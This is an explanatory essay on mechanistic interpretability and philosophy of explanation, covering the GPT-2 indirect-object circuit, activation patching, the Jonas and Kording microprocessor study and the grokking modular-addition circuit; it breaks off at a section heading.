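# Whether finding a causal mechanism in a neural network yields understanding when the mechanism is opaque

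## What does it mean to find a causal mechanism in a neural network?

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many simple calculations. The results depend on the network's weights, which can number in the billions. An automatic training process sets these weights rather than a programmer, so engineers can build a network that writes good English without knowing how it does so. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the calculations inside a trained network and relating them to what the network does.

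To find a causal mechanism, researchers typically experiment by changing something inside the network, running it again and comparing the outputs. If changing one part alters the behaviour, they conclude that the part belongs to the cause. Such a finding can be solid even when researchers have little idea what the part is doing, or when their account of it is too long for anyone to hold in mind.

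### From a sentence to the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that dates from 2017. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a tiny transformer by present standards. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it continues with "Mary". In this task, which researchers call indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to name the person who receives the drink, not the one who gives it.

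The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of 768 numbers that encodes the token and its position in the sentence. These lists pass through twelve layers, each containing attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. At the final "to", for instance, a head assigns a weight to every token so far and copies in a weighted average of the information at those positions. GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer, 144 in all. The MLP works on each position separately, using neurons that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass the result through a simple nonlinear function. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total at each position, called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into a score,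 or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns these logits into probabilities.

For IOI only two logits matter much, and researchers usually track the gap between them. In *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial for the interpretability library TransformerLens, "Mary" scores 18.09 and "John" 15.35 on a sentence of the same pattern, a logit difference of 2.74. Since probabilities grow exponentially with logits, "Mary" is about fifteen times as likely as "John" (70% against 4.5%). Across 100,000 such sentences, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, measured an average difference of 3.56, with the right name ahead 99.3% of the time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this gap to the probability of "Mary" alone, because it cancels out the effect of any part of the network that only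 makes names in general more likely to come next.

### Why a full list of weights is not an explanation

Anyone can download GPT-2 small and print every weight, along with every number it computes before it outputs "Mary". In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, the philosophers Millière and Buckner grant that one could in principle write out an entire language model as a single mathematical function, but they regard the result as useless for explaining what the model does in a particular case. Answering "how does it do that?" with "it predicts the next token" or "it multiplies matrices" is an example of what they call the re-description fallacy. Both answers are true of GPT-2 whether it picks "Mary" or gets the name wrong.

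Reading neurons one at a time also explains little, because a single neuron often responds to several things that have no obvious connection. A popular hypothesis is that networks represent more properties of text than they have neurons, and so spread each property over many neurons in overlapping patterns. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, often as directions in the space of activations (the numbers that parts of the network produce on a given input). In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add the causal condition that turning a feature up or down should change the related behaviour. They also warn that a network may use concepts that people have no words for.

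A circuit is a set of connected components proposed as the part of the network that produces a given behaviour. "Mechanism" is a looser term. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) takes it from the literature on causality, where it means a chain of causes from an initial event to a final one. In a language model, the chain starts with the prompt and ends with the output, and anything in between could be a link.

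### Causes and correlates

Suppose a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, on GPT-2's activations and finds that it can tell, from the numbers at the final "to", which name occurred twice. The probe's success shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to choose "Mary". Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one might work out the word from the ripples, but nothing in the pond uses that information. The weights that attention heads assign to tokens are also weak evidence of what the model uses, since one can switch off many heads in a trained model with hardly any effect on its performance.

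Probing was the standard approach in the late 2010s, when language models had outgrown inspection by hand. By the account of Mueller and colleagues, the turn to causal methods gathered pace in 2020, when other researchers published a way to score neurons and heads by what happens when one interferes with them. The underlying idea is the philosopher David Lewis's: an effect depends on a cause if the effect would occur given the cause and would not occur without it. For networks this becomes a quantity, the indirect effect:

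IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the prompt, m is some measure of the output, such as the logit difference, and z is the activation under study, which has the value z₁ on an ordinary run. The "do" means that the researcher has set z to another value, z₂, and let the rest of the calculation proceed. Such a clean substitution is usually impossible in a brain or an economy, but in a neural network it takes a few lines of code and anyone can repeat it exactly.

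### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation, the crudest intervention, removes a component's contribution. One can set the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the output's usual average. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros, so they instead replaced each output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names, such as one in which Mary and John go to the store and Ann gives the drink. This average preserves information about the sentence's grammar but removes information about which name was repeated in the original prompt.

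If ablating a head makes the logit difference fall, the output depended on that head, at least on these sentences and with the rest of the model intact. But if the logit difference barely falls, the head may still have contributed to the output in the intact model. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three of the heads that normally copy "Mary" into the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so.

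Activation patching is more selective. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set it out as three runs of the model. The clean run uses the original prompt, and the researcher saves the activations. The next run uses an altered prompt with a different answer: "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which calls for "John". The final run repeats the altered prompt, except that the researcher overwrites one activation with its saved value from the clean run. If the output swings back towards "Mary", that activation carried something relevant to the choice. The usual score is

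effect = (LD patched − LD altered) / (LD clean − LD altered)

where LD is the logit of the clean answer minus the logit of the other name. In the TransformerLens tutorial, which uses eight sentences of this pattern, LD averages +3.55 on the clean prompts and −3.55 on the altered ones. A patch that lifted it from −3.55 to 0 would score 0.5, and one that restored the clean answer completely would score 1.

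One patch from that tutorial replaces the whole residual stream at the name before "gave". In the earliest layers, this restores the clean answer almost entirely, because that name is the only difference between the prompts and overwriting it there amounts to retyping it. The patch is more informative in later layers. It keeps working at that position until around layer 7 (counting from zero), and over layers 7 and 8 the effect moves to the final "to". Something in those layers must therefore carry the information from the name to the final "to", and when TransformerLens patched heads individually, heads in those layers were among the ones that mattered.

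Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. Copying a clean activation into the altered run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying an altered activation into the clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on the clean one. If two heads must both work for the model to output "Mary", restoring either alone does nothing, so a researcher who only restores activations will miss them, but breaking either one prevents the answer. If either head is enough on its own, breaking one does nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back.

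Patching also picks out only what differs between the two prompts. Any component that detects that a name should come next works identically in both runs and scores zero, even if it is essential. Altering the prompt in a different way, such as swapping the order of "Mary" and "John" at the start, traces different properties. When Zhang and Nanda repeated the IOI search with single-head patches, they got different sets of heads depending on how they altered the prompt. They found at most one of the three heads that copy the name, whether they scored by probability or by logit difference. All the heads they found belonged to the known circuit, so the method missed some heads but gave no false positives. Ordinary patching also doesn't show how the parts connect. Researchers trace those connections with path patching, which replaces an activation only in the input to one particular later component.

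Steering pushes activations along a chosen direction to change behaviour. The best-known case is a direction in the residual stream that makes a chatbot more or less likely to refuse requests. When steering works, it proves that the direction can be used to control the behaviour, but Barez and colleagues caution that it does not prove that the direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal. In the IOI task, a "Mary minus John" direction exists in the final residual stream because the logits are computed from that stream, and adding enough of that direction will make the model output "Mary" whatever the heads did beforehand. An experimenter could fully control the answer this way without learning anything about how GPT-2 normally reaches it.

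### The 2022 circuit

Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research used these tools to explain a natural behaviour in a language model, working backwards from the output. To their knowledge, it was the largest end-to-end account of such a behaviour at the time.

Most of the direct effect that raises "Mary" above "John" comes from three heads in layers 9 and 10. On IOI sentences, they place on average 59% of their attention on the right name. To check that they copy names in general, the team simulated perfect attention to a name and looked at what each head would write. The name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so the team called them "name mover heads". Two other heads push down the name they attend to. The team could only speculate that this guards against overconfident mistakes.

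Name movers would copy "John" just as readily if other heads did not shift their attention away from that name. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, called "S-inhibition heads" (S for the subject of the sentence), do this using information they read from the second "John". Patching these heads with activations from sentences with unrelated names made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads transmit both which name to avoid and which position to avoid, and the position has the larger effect.

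The information about the repetition comes from earlier layers. "Duplicate token heads" attend from the second "John" back to the first. "Induction heads" detect the repetition indirectly, by attending to the word just after the first "John", where "previous token heads" have stored information about the name before it. Including the "backup name movers", the heads that filled in during the ablation, the circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Its main steps are to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

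When the team ablated the attention heads outside the circuit, the model kept 87% of its original logit difference. They then tried a harder test, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether this affected both equally. It did when they removed random heads or whole classes of heads. But a search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal made the two logit differences diverge by as much as 3.09, most of the original 3.56. The team also left the MLPs largely unexamined, although the model cannot do the task without the ones after the first layer.

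The account did yield a prediction. If GPT-2 relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should confuse it. When the team inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model favoured the giver in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of the giver had no such effect. The team conceded that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

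GPT-2 small was already far behind the leading models in 2022, and the circuit is now part of the field's history, though researchers still use it as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the task partly because a one-token answer is easy to mark and partly because results can be compared with an existing circuit.

### Three questions about a mechanism

"They found the mechanism" can mean that a causal claim is true, that the description attached to it is right, or that a person can understand it. The IOI work is detailed enough to show that one of these can hold without another.

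Interventions can support or refute the claim that a certain head in layer 9 helps to produce "Mary" on sentences like these. A researcher can establish this without any idea of what the head does. Interventions can also mislead, for instance if they force the network into a state that it never reaches unaided.

Calling a head a "name mover" also implies that it copies whichever name it attends to. The ablation could not have established that, so the separate copying test was necessary. The description of the induction heads is shakier, although the evidence that they matter is good. The label comes from earlier work, in which such heads continue repeated sequences by finding what followed last time and predicting it again. In the IOI circuit, their output instead serves as a pointer to the first "John", and Wang and colleagues did not investigate how that works.

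Comprehension concerns what people can do with the finding. Someone who has read the one-sentence summary of the circuit can come up with the sentence about Mary's good day. Nobody could do anything similar with the sets of heads from the deliberate search. Removing these sets had a large, measured effect, but they mixed heads from several classes and usually had no meaning that the team could identify. Barez and colleagues likewise list causal validity and human interpretability as separate dimensions on which to judge a result. They complain that in current practice explanations are often judged by how persuasive they are, when they should be judged by whether they are faithful to the model.

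An opaque mechanism is one that researchers have located and tested by intervention but that a person cannot follow or summarise. For example, an automated search of a large model might return 4,000 connections, with good evidence that they reproduce some behaviour on their own and that the behaviour disappears without them. The causal claim might be better supported than any in the IOI paper, and each connection might have a correct description. A reader who had worked through all 4,000 could still be unable to say why the model chose one word over another, or what it would do with a new sentence. Even a mechanism with three components would be opaque if it depended on a property of text for which people have no concept. Whether the discoverers of an opaque mechanism understand the model depends on what one means by understanding.

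## Does knowing the cause amount to understanding?

Philosophers have several theories of what it takes to explain or understand something, and an opaque mechanism meets the criteria of some but not others. It is hard to compare these theories on neural networks because nobody knows what a full understanding of a large network would look like. A computer chip is an easier case because people designed it and engineers can say exactly how it works.

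### Breaking a chip one transistor at a time

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502 chip to see whether they would recover what engineers already know about it. The chip ran the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and a virtually identical one ran an early Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip's silicon under a microscope, traced its 3,510 transistors (electrical switches) and the wires between them, and built a simulation that tracks the voltage on every wire and can run commercial games. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on it, and treated the games as three behaviours of one animal.

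To look for causes, they forced one transistor at a time permanently into its "on" state and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Forcing on any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game. Another 200 each stopped two games, and 186 each stopped just one. The rest, about 45%, made no difference.

If certain transistors in a microprocessor stick, Donkey Kong does not start, but other games still do. A neuroscientist who found brain cells that mattered for only one behaviour might well conclude that the cells specialise in it. Jonas and Kording joke that there may be a "Donkey Kong transistor", but they call the finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors belong to small circuits that do simple jobs, such as adding binary digits, and none is specific to a game.

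Engineering students learn instead that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and fetches the next. If the instruction is to add the numbers in two registers, which store one byte each, the decoder switches on the arithmetic unit, which contains a byte-wide adder. That adder is made mostly of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

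A person might have the list of lesion results, the complete wiring diagram with its simulator, or the textbook account. Most people would say that only the textbook account brings understanding. The theories do not all agree, and the simulator is the hardest case for them. It also most resembles an opaque mechanism in a neural network, since everything in it is correct but hardly anyone could follow it.

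### What would have happened otherwise

Ablation and patching share their central idea with interventionism, the philosopher James Woodward's theory of explanation. Woodward (1997) argues that a good explanation shows how an outcome would have changed under other conditions, as well as that it was to be expected. This lets us answer "what if things had been different" questions. Hitchcock and Woodward add that these changes are idealised interventions, which affect the outcome only through the variable the experimenter sets. Forcing a single transistor on in a simulation is about as close to that ideal as an experiment can get.

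On this theory the lesion results do explain something. They cover 10,530 what-if questions, one for each of 3,510 transistors in each of three games. But every question is about a single transistor stuck "on". The results don't show what would happen if two transistors stuck at once, or if one stuck "off". They also don't cover Asteroids, a fourth game that came with the simulator but was left out of the study. Jonas and Kording doubt that the results would carry over to other games at all.

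The simulator can be used to answer all of these questions, and many that the textbook account can't, such as which frame would go wrong if a certain transistor failed. If the better explanation is the one that answers more what-if questions, the simulator is by far the better explanation. Franklin-Hall (2016) raises this difficulty in general terms in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*. Interventionism can easily show that high-level explanations, such as those of biology or psychology, are genuine explanations, but its early versions give no reason to think that they are ever better than fine-grained physical ones.

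A circuit of 4,000 well-tested connections, found in a language model by automated search, would therefore do very well by Woodward's standard, because anyone with the circuit and a computer could find out what the model would do under any number of changes. But they could answer the same questions in the same way by running the original model.

### Parts, activities and organisation

A rival school holds that to explain something is to show the mechanism that produces it. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they produce regular changes from a set-up to a finish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this definition among the most cited. In a nerve cell, for instance, ion channels are entities and their opening is an activity. The mechanism depends on which channels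 open, where, and in what order.

According to Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, scientists arrive at mechanistic explanations by breaking a behaviour down into simpler operations (decomposition) and matching each operation to a part that performs it (localisation). Sometimes they also rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition). The lesion results are only a first step, because they identify parts but not what each part does or how the parts work together.

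As with GPT-2's name movers, showing that a component matters does not show what it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, give an example from zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts the bird's song, yet birds with permanent damage to that region recover. The brief silencing had disrupted downstream circuits, so its effect did not isolate what the region itself does.

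Hu and colleagues recommend finding out what a component does by first stating the operation it might perform, then working out what else should change if the statement is true. Suppose someone suspects that a transistor passes on the carry when the chip adds two digits. Forcing it on should then spoil some sums without affecting instructions that involve no addition. Starting up Donkey Kong is useless as a test of this because it mixes thousands of different instructions. Jonas and Kording concede that their lesions would have been far more meaningful if they had controlled which code the chip was running.

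Finding out how such operations are organised, meaning how they depend on one another, takes further experiments. Hu and colleagues cite a study of mice preparing a movement, in which activity on both sides of the brain predicts what the mouse is about to do. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the end of the delay preceding the movement. Together, but not separately, these results suggest that each side can maintain the plan alone and restore it in the other.

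The chip's wiring diagram is harder for the mechanists to dismiss, because it literally satisfies the definition. It includes every entity and every connection, and the activity of each transistor is simple and well known. But nobody will learn the cycle of fetching, decoding and carrying out instructions by reading through 3,510 transistors and their connections. Jonas and Kording looked at an algorithm that grouped the transistors by their wiring, and it had found several "types" of transistor on a chip that physically has only one.

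Mechanists answer that mechanisms nest inside one another. An adder, for example, is a mechanism made of gates and also a single part of the arithmetic unit. According to Rabiza, explanations stop at whatever parts a field treats as unproblematic, and practical concerns and people's interests determine which parts those are. A computer architect can reasonably stop at registers and adders. This deals with the wiring diagram problem, but only by making the stopping point depend on who wants the explanation.

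### Is the explanation in the silicon or in the head?

Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation needs someone to understand it. On the ontic view, an explanation consists of real things in the world, such as the stuck transistor and its effects, so Donkey Kong's failure had an explanation before anyone looked for one. On the epistemic view, an explanation is a representation that makes the failure understandable or predictable to somebody, perhaps by simplifying it.

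Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take the ontic view of explanation for neural networks. They argue that a network that generalises to new inputs must have learned some structure from its training data, and that its computations over that structure already amount to an implicit explanation of its behaviour, which the researcher's job is to extract. They call the extracted explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that the intermediate states it predicts match the network's activations at each layer. This is a stronger standard than behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation get the outputs right.

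The chip simulator would score perfectly on the stronger measure, since it reproduces every voltage along the way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not think this is enough for understanding. They follow philosophers who hold that a person understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. An opaque mechanism can supply the accurate explanation, but the person does not grasp it. Several philosophers have tried to say what grasping an explanation consists of.

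### Tests of grasp

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed in 2005 that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences in qualitative terms, without doing the exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a collection of moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

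A student with the textbook account of the chip passes this test. The student can predict that nothing will run if the instruction decoder breaks, and that programs will keep running for a while but get their sums wrong if the adder breaks. Someone with the lesion list can only look up results already in it, and someone with the simulator has to run the exact calculation every time, which the test rules out. The IOI circuit from 2022 does better than the list or the simulator, because people could guess from its one-sentence summary that mentioning Mary an extra time would cause GPT-2 to make mistakes.

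On Daniel Wilkenfeld's account, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi present it, people understand a set of observations if they have a more concise version from which they could reproduce the data or predict more of it. The lesion list fails this test because it is the data. But the wiring diagram compresses the data greatly. The simulated chip produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data on its internal state every second it runs, and all of it follows from one fixed diagram and the program in memory.

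If understanding were only compression, the diagram would count. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file does not generally bring more understanding than the original, so the compression has to be of a kind that helps someone understand. That is surely right, but it makes the definition circular, because it uses "understand" to define understanding. The natural fix is to ask what a person can unpack without help, which is close to de Regt and Dieks's test.

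A further distinction separates knowing why from understanding why. A child may know, because an adult said so, that faulty wiring caused a fire, and still have no idea how wiring can do that. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, uses this standard example and gives the difference a logical form. Write t : φ for "t explains φ", and K for "the person knows that". Then

knowing why φ: there is a t such that K(t : φ)

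understanding why φ: there are t₁ and t₂ such that K(t₂ : (t₁ : φ))

On this analysis, to understand why something happened, a person must know both what explains it and why that explains it. Jonas and Kording's experiment supplies only the first. It shows, for example, that Donkey Kong does not start because a certain transistor is stuck on, but not why that transistor matters to the game. The missing part might be that the transistor passes on the carry, and the game needs correct sums to find its next instruction. Much the same holds for a language model whose behaviour disappears when researchers ablate a set of heads that no one can describe.

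All of this concerns single facts. Philosophers also discuss objectual understanding, the understanding of a whole subject, such as the chip or English grammar. It requires grasping how the items in the subject connect. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) draws on work in which the connections may be merely logical or probabilistic, so that people can have some objectual understanding without any actual explanation. Of the accounts that require a grasp, this is the easiest to satisfy. Even so, the lesion list connects each transistor only to three games, not to other transistors, which gives very little basis for understanding the chip.

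### What makes a system opaque

Opacity is the lack of this kind of knowledge or grasp. Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements (roughly, everything about it that bears on what the person wants to find out). A process is essentially opaque if the person, given their nature, could never know them all. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, adopt the first definition and note that "know" could be replaced with "grasp", where grasping an element involves using it to draw inferences, make decisions or complete tasks.

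If the relevant elements of the simulated chip are its transistors and wires, the simulator's owner knows them all, so the chip is not opaque in the sense of having unknown elements. But the owner can reason with almost none of them, and in that sense the chip is opaque. The 4,000-connection circuit is opaque in this second sense too.

Florian Boge distinguishes two kinds of opacity. In the first, people do not know how training alters a network in response to data. In the second, which Boge calls w-opacity, they do not know what information in the data the trained network has learned to use. A three-component circuit that depends on a property of text for which people have no concept is w-opaque, even if they know its wiring well. The chip is not opaque in this way, because its designers chose what every signal would stand for.

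Someone could also give a complete account of a circuit in a finished network, such as the IOI circuit, without knowing why training produced that circuit and not another. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, note that engineers have full access to the training process and still do not understand much of what happens in it. They trace this to features that training shares with complex systems in nature, such as the tendency of a small difference in the starting weights to grow into a large one.

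### Can partial, idealised or shared understanding be enough?

So far the opaque mechanism fails every test that involves a person. Defenders of causal findings have three replies, each at least partly right.

Understanding comes in degrees. Wei uses the example of why the Earth orbits the Sun. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps it in orbit understands why by classroom standards, but an undergraduate seminar would expect more, and a panel of astrophysicists more still. Wei's logic therefore has several levels of understanding, with knowing why as the lowest. On that scale, the lesion results provide some understanding, and Jonas and Kording regard knowing where a function is located as a first step.

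More experiments of this kind would not necessarily lead to a deeper understanding. Forcing every possible pair of transistors on would take about 6.2 million runs for each game and produce a much longer list. That list would help only someone who already had an idea of which pairs to compare, as the experimenters with the mice did.

Textbooks also idealise the chip. They treat each wire as carrying a 0 or a 1, although the real voltages vary continuously, and they mostly ignore individual transistors. Few engineers would say that this spoils their understanding. The philosophers of science whom Oh and Jin survey, among them Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik, agree that the value of an idealisation depends on more than its accuracy. A partly false model can make clear some features of a system that a fully accurate description would obscure.

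This suggests replacing the 4,000 connections of an opaque mechanism with a simple explanation that is nearly right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are wary of that. They class explanations that rely on idealisation as epistemic, and so as outside mechanistic interpretability proper, though they accept that such explanations can yield useful rules of thumb. They do allow coarse explanations. The precision needed depends on the explanation's purpose, and someone who wants to guarantee a model's safety will need more than someone who wants to nudge its behaviour. People may trust a simplified explanation where it fails. Engineers know when they can no longer treat a voltage as a clean 0 or 1, but researchers would have to find out where a simplification of a neural network fails, and they could not do so from the simplified explanation alone.

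The remaining reply is that no single person needs to understand the whole mechanism. Kästner and Crook describe science as a collective practice in which people with different skills and tools slowly build up shared findings. Laypeople often trust a technology because they believe that someone understands it deeply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly allow for help from tools. Their "principle of explanatory optimism" is the conjecture that people could understand everything important about how a neural network behaves, given enough time, concise explanations, memory aids and other tools. A weaker version is that people could understand most of what is important. They don't argue for either version, but they think interpretability research could hardly succeed if the weaker one were false.

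Engineers can share an understanding of a chip. One can know the adder and another the decoder, and each needs to know only the inputs and outputs of the other's part. This depends on the chip having parts with simple boundaries. If 3,510 people each memorised the lesion results for one transistor, the group would know the whole list but understand no more than its members. The same would be true of 4,000 people who each memorised one connection. Software can help a person search for better parts, but software that only runs the mechanism gives the user an answer without a reason for it.

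### From philosophy to interpretability research

Kästner and Crook were among the first philosophers to defend mechanistic interpretability as a research strategy. They object that most other methods for explaining AI each answer a narrow question, such as which words or pixels influenced a decision, and that the answers never add up to an account of how the system works. In their view, people need to know the system's functional organisation because this allows them to predict its behaviour in untested situations. They mention CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on it. Once researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond to both pictures and written words, they could easily explain this mistake and expect similar ones elsewhere.

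Their main case is a circuit that detects curves in an image classifier called InceptionV1. The circuit spans five early layers and has about 50,000 parameters, yet its discoverers could describe the algorithm in a few sentences: simple edge detectors combine into lines, and lines into curves. To test the description, one of them set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. Rabiza uses the same case to illustrate decomposition, localisation and recomposition. The description also meets a standard that Jonas and Kording propose for brains, that people understand a part when they can describe it well enough to replace it with a synthetic one. The lesion list and a copy of the wiring don't meet this standard, because neither would show anyone how to design a replacement adder.

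Kästner and Crook argue that large models are not too complex for this, because researchers look for patterns rather than parameters, and patterns recur. They also argue that people who lack the necessary concepts can invent new ones, as scientists regularly do. They see little reason to think that networks contain structure so alien that humans could never grasp it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat this as an open question. They use "alien concepts" to mean concepts that matter to a model's computation but that no one could translate into human terms, and they warn that interpretability may be fundamentally limited if models contain many of them. How often researchers find short descriptions like the one for curves is an empirical question.

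Rabiza is more cautious about whether the philosophers' vocabulary fits. Single neurons explain little, so researchers turn to larger or more scattered structures, and it is unclear whether those count as entities in the mechanists' sense. Rabiza assumes for the sake of argument that they do, reasoning that they are abstractions of something in the hardware.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, draw two lessons from the same literature. The first is that mechanisms nest, so no level of description is the only mechanistic one, and researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The second is that the field undervalues the study of behaviour. A careful record of where a model fails and what it does in odd cases shows researchers what the mechanism has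 to explain. The chip supports this point, because "Donkey Kong starts" describes its behaviour so crudely that no experiment aimed at explaining it could have found an adder.

In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turn the philosophers' criteria into a checklist of explanatory virtues, which they regard as signs that an explanation is true. They take accuracy and precision from Bayesian accounts, and simplicity and fruitfulness (success with new data) from Thomas Kuhn. From David Deutsch comes the requirement that an explanation be hard to vary, so that no small change would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity. The last source is the tradition that explains events by general laws. Most of the virtues have a formula. Co-explanation, for instance, measures how much better an explanation E accounts for observations x₁, x₂, … together than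 one at a time:

CoEx(E) = log [ P(x₁, x₂, … | E) / ( P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E) × … ) ]

Co-explanation does not distinguish the lesion list from a perfect theory of the chip. The list gives every recorded result a probability of 1, as a perfect theory would, so both are perfectly accurate on those results and have a co-explanation of log(1/1), which is zero. Zero is the score one would hope for from a list of separate facts, but not a score that sets the list apart from the theory. Fruitfulness, another item on the checklist, does distinguish them, because the list makes no predictions about a fourth game.

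Ayonrinde and Jaburi applied the checklist to four methods, including circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features. They found that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general principles. These are largely the virtues that an opaque mechanism lacks. Such a mechanism can still be highly accurate, and accuracy is the virtue that researchers already test for.

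Oh and Jin argue that when scientists use a network to study something else, such as a disease or the climate, a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it do not together explain the thing being studied, even if both are perfect. A model is reliable if its predictions match the outcomes, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Neither condition requires the model to reach its predictions in the way that nature produces the outcomes. They apply this to circuits too, which give more detail than a list of influential inputs, but only about the network. Scientists can take a circuit as a hypothesis about a disease, but they need independent theory or experiments on the disease itself to find out whether it is true.

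## How comprehensible are the mechanisms found so far?

Researchers have traced some mechanisms that fit into a single formula and others that fill graphs with tens of thousands of connections. The causal evidence can be good in either case, but the mechanisms differ in how much a reader can work out without running the network.

### A mechanism with a formula

The clearest case is a tiny transformer that Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained only on modular addition, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Its task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 + 20, for example, the correct answer is 7. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

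The network soon answered the training pairs perfectly but did badly on pairs it hadn't been trained on. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get those right too, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. By then it must have been doing something other than looking up stored answers.

From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out that it was doing trigonometry. The network places each number on a circle, using a sine and a cosine as coordinates. In a modulo-7 version, 3 would sit three sevenths of the way round and 5 would sit five sevenths of the way round. Together they make eight sevenths of a turn, which ends at the same point as one seventh. To combine the two positions, the network uses an identity from school mathematics:

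cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers, and w is the angle that stands for one unit. The output weights then turn the result back by each possible answer c, which gives that answer the score

score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7)

where the whole number k, the frequency, is how many times the numbers 0 to 6 go round the circle. For 3 + 5 with k = 1, the answer 1 scores cos(2π), which is 1. The answers 0 and 2 score 0.62, 3 and 6 score −0.22, and 4 and 5 score −0.90.

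With one frequency, the right answer leads by 0.38 modulo 7, but modulo 113 the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from several frequencies. The right answer scores highest at every frequency, but the wrong answers that score next highest differ. Modulo 7, k = 2 gives only −0.22 to the answers 0 and 2, and 0.62 to 4 and 5. With both frequencies added, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer 0.40. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

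A weighted sum of these five waves accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores, across all pairs and all possible answers. Substituting the formula's scores for the network's own lowered the test loss, a measure of error, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

Anyone with a pocket calculator can use this description to work out the network's answer to a new sum, along with rough scores for the wrong answers. Nanda and colleagues also used it to measure the loss during training, first with only the five frequencies left in and then with only those five taken out. They found that the trigonometric circuit had been growing steadily before the jump in accuracy, which came when training removed the memorised answers that had been interfering.

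The formula does not hold for every network that adds in this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper, cites earlier work in which changing the training settings produced a different circuit. One-layer networks without attention used half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 instead of five for addition modulo 113.

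Modular multiplication at first looked much harder to understand, because researchers who analysed networks that had learned it found every frequency in use and no tidy algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this untidiness to the analysis. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 3⁰ = 1, 3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4 and 3⁵ = 5. To multiply 2 by 5, one can therefore add their exponents, 2 and 5, to get 3⁷. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁷ equals 3¹, or 3, which is also the value of 10 modulo 7. When the numbers are labelled by their exponents, only a few frequencies remain, and the network is again adding on a circle. Until someone tried these coordinates, a careful researcher could reasonably have called the mechanism opaque.

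### Thousands of simple rules

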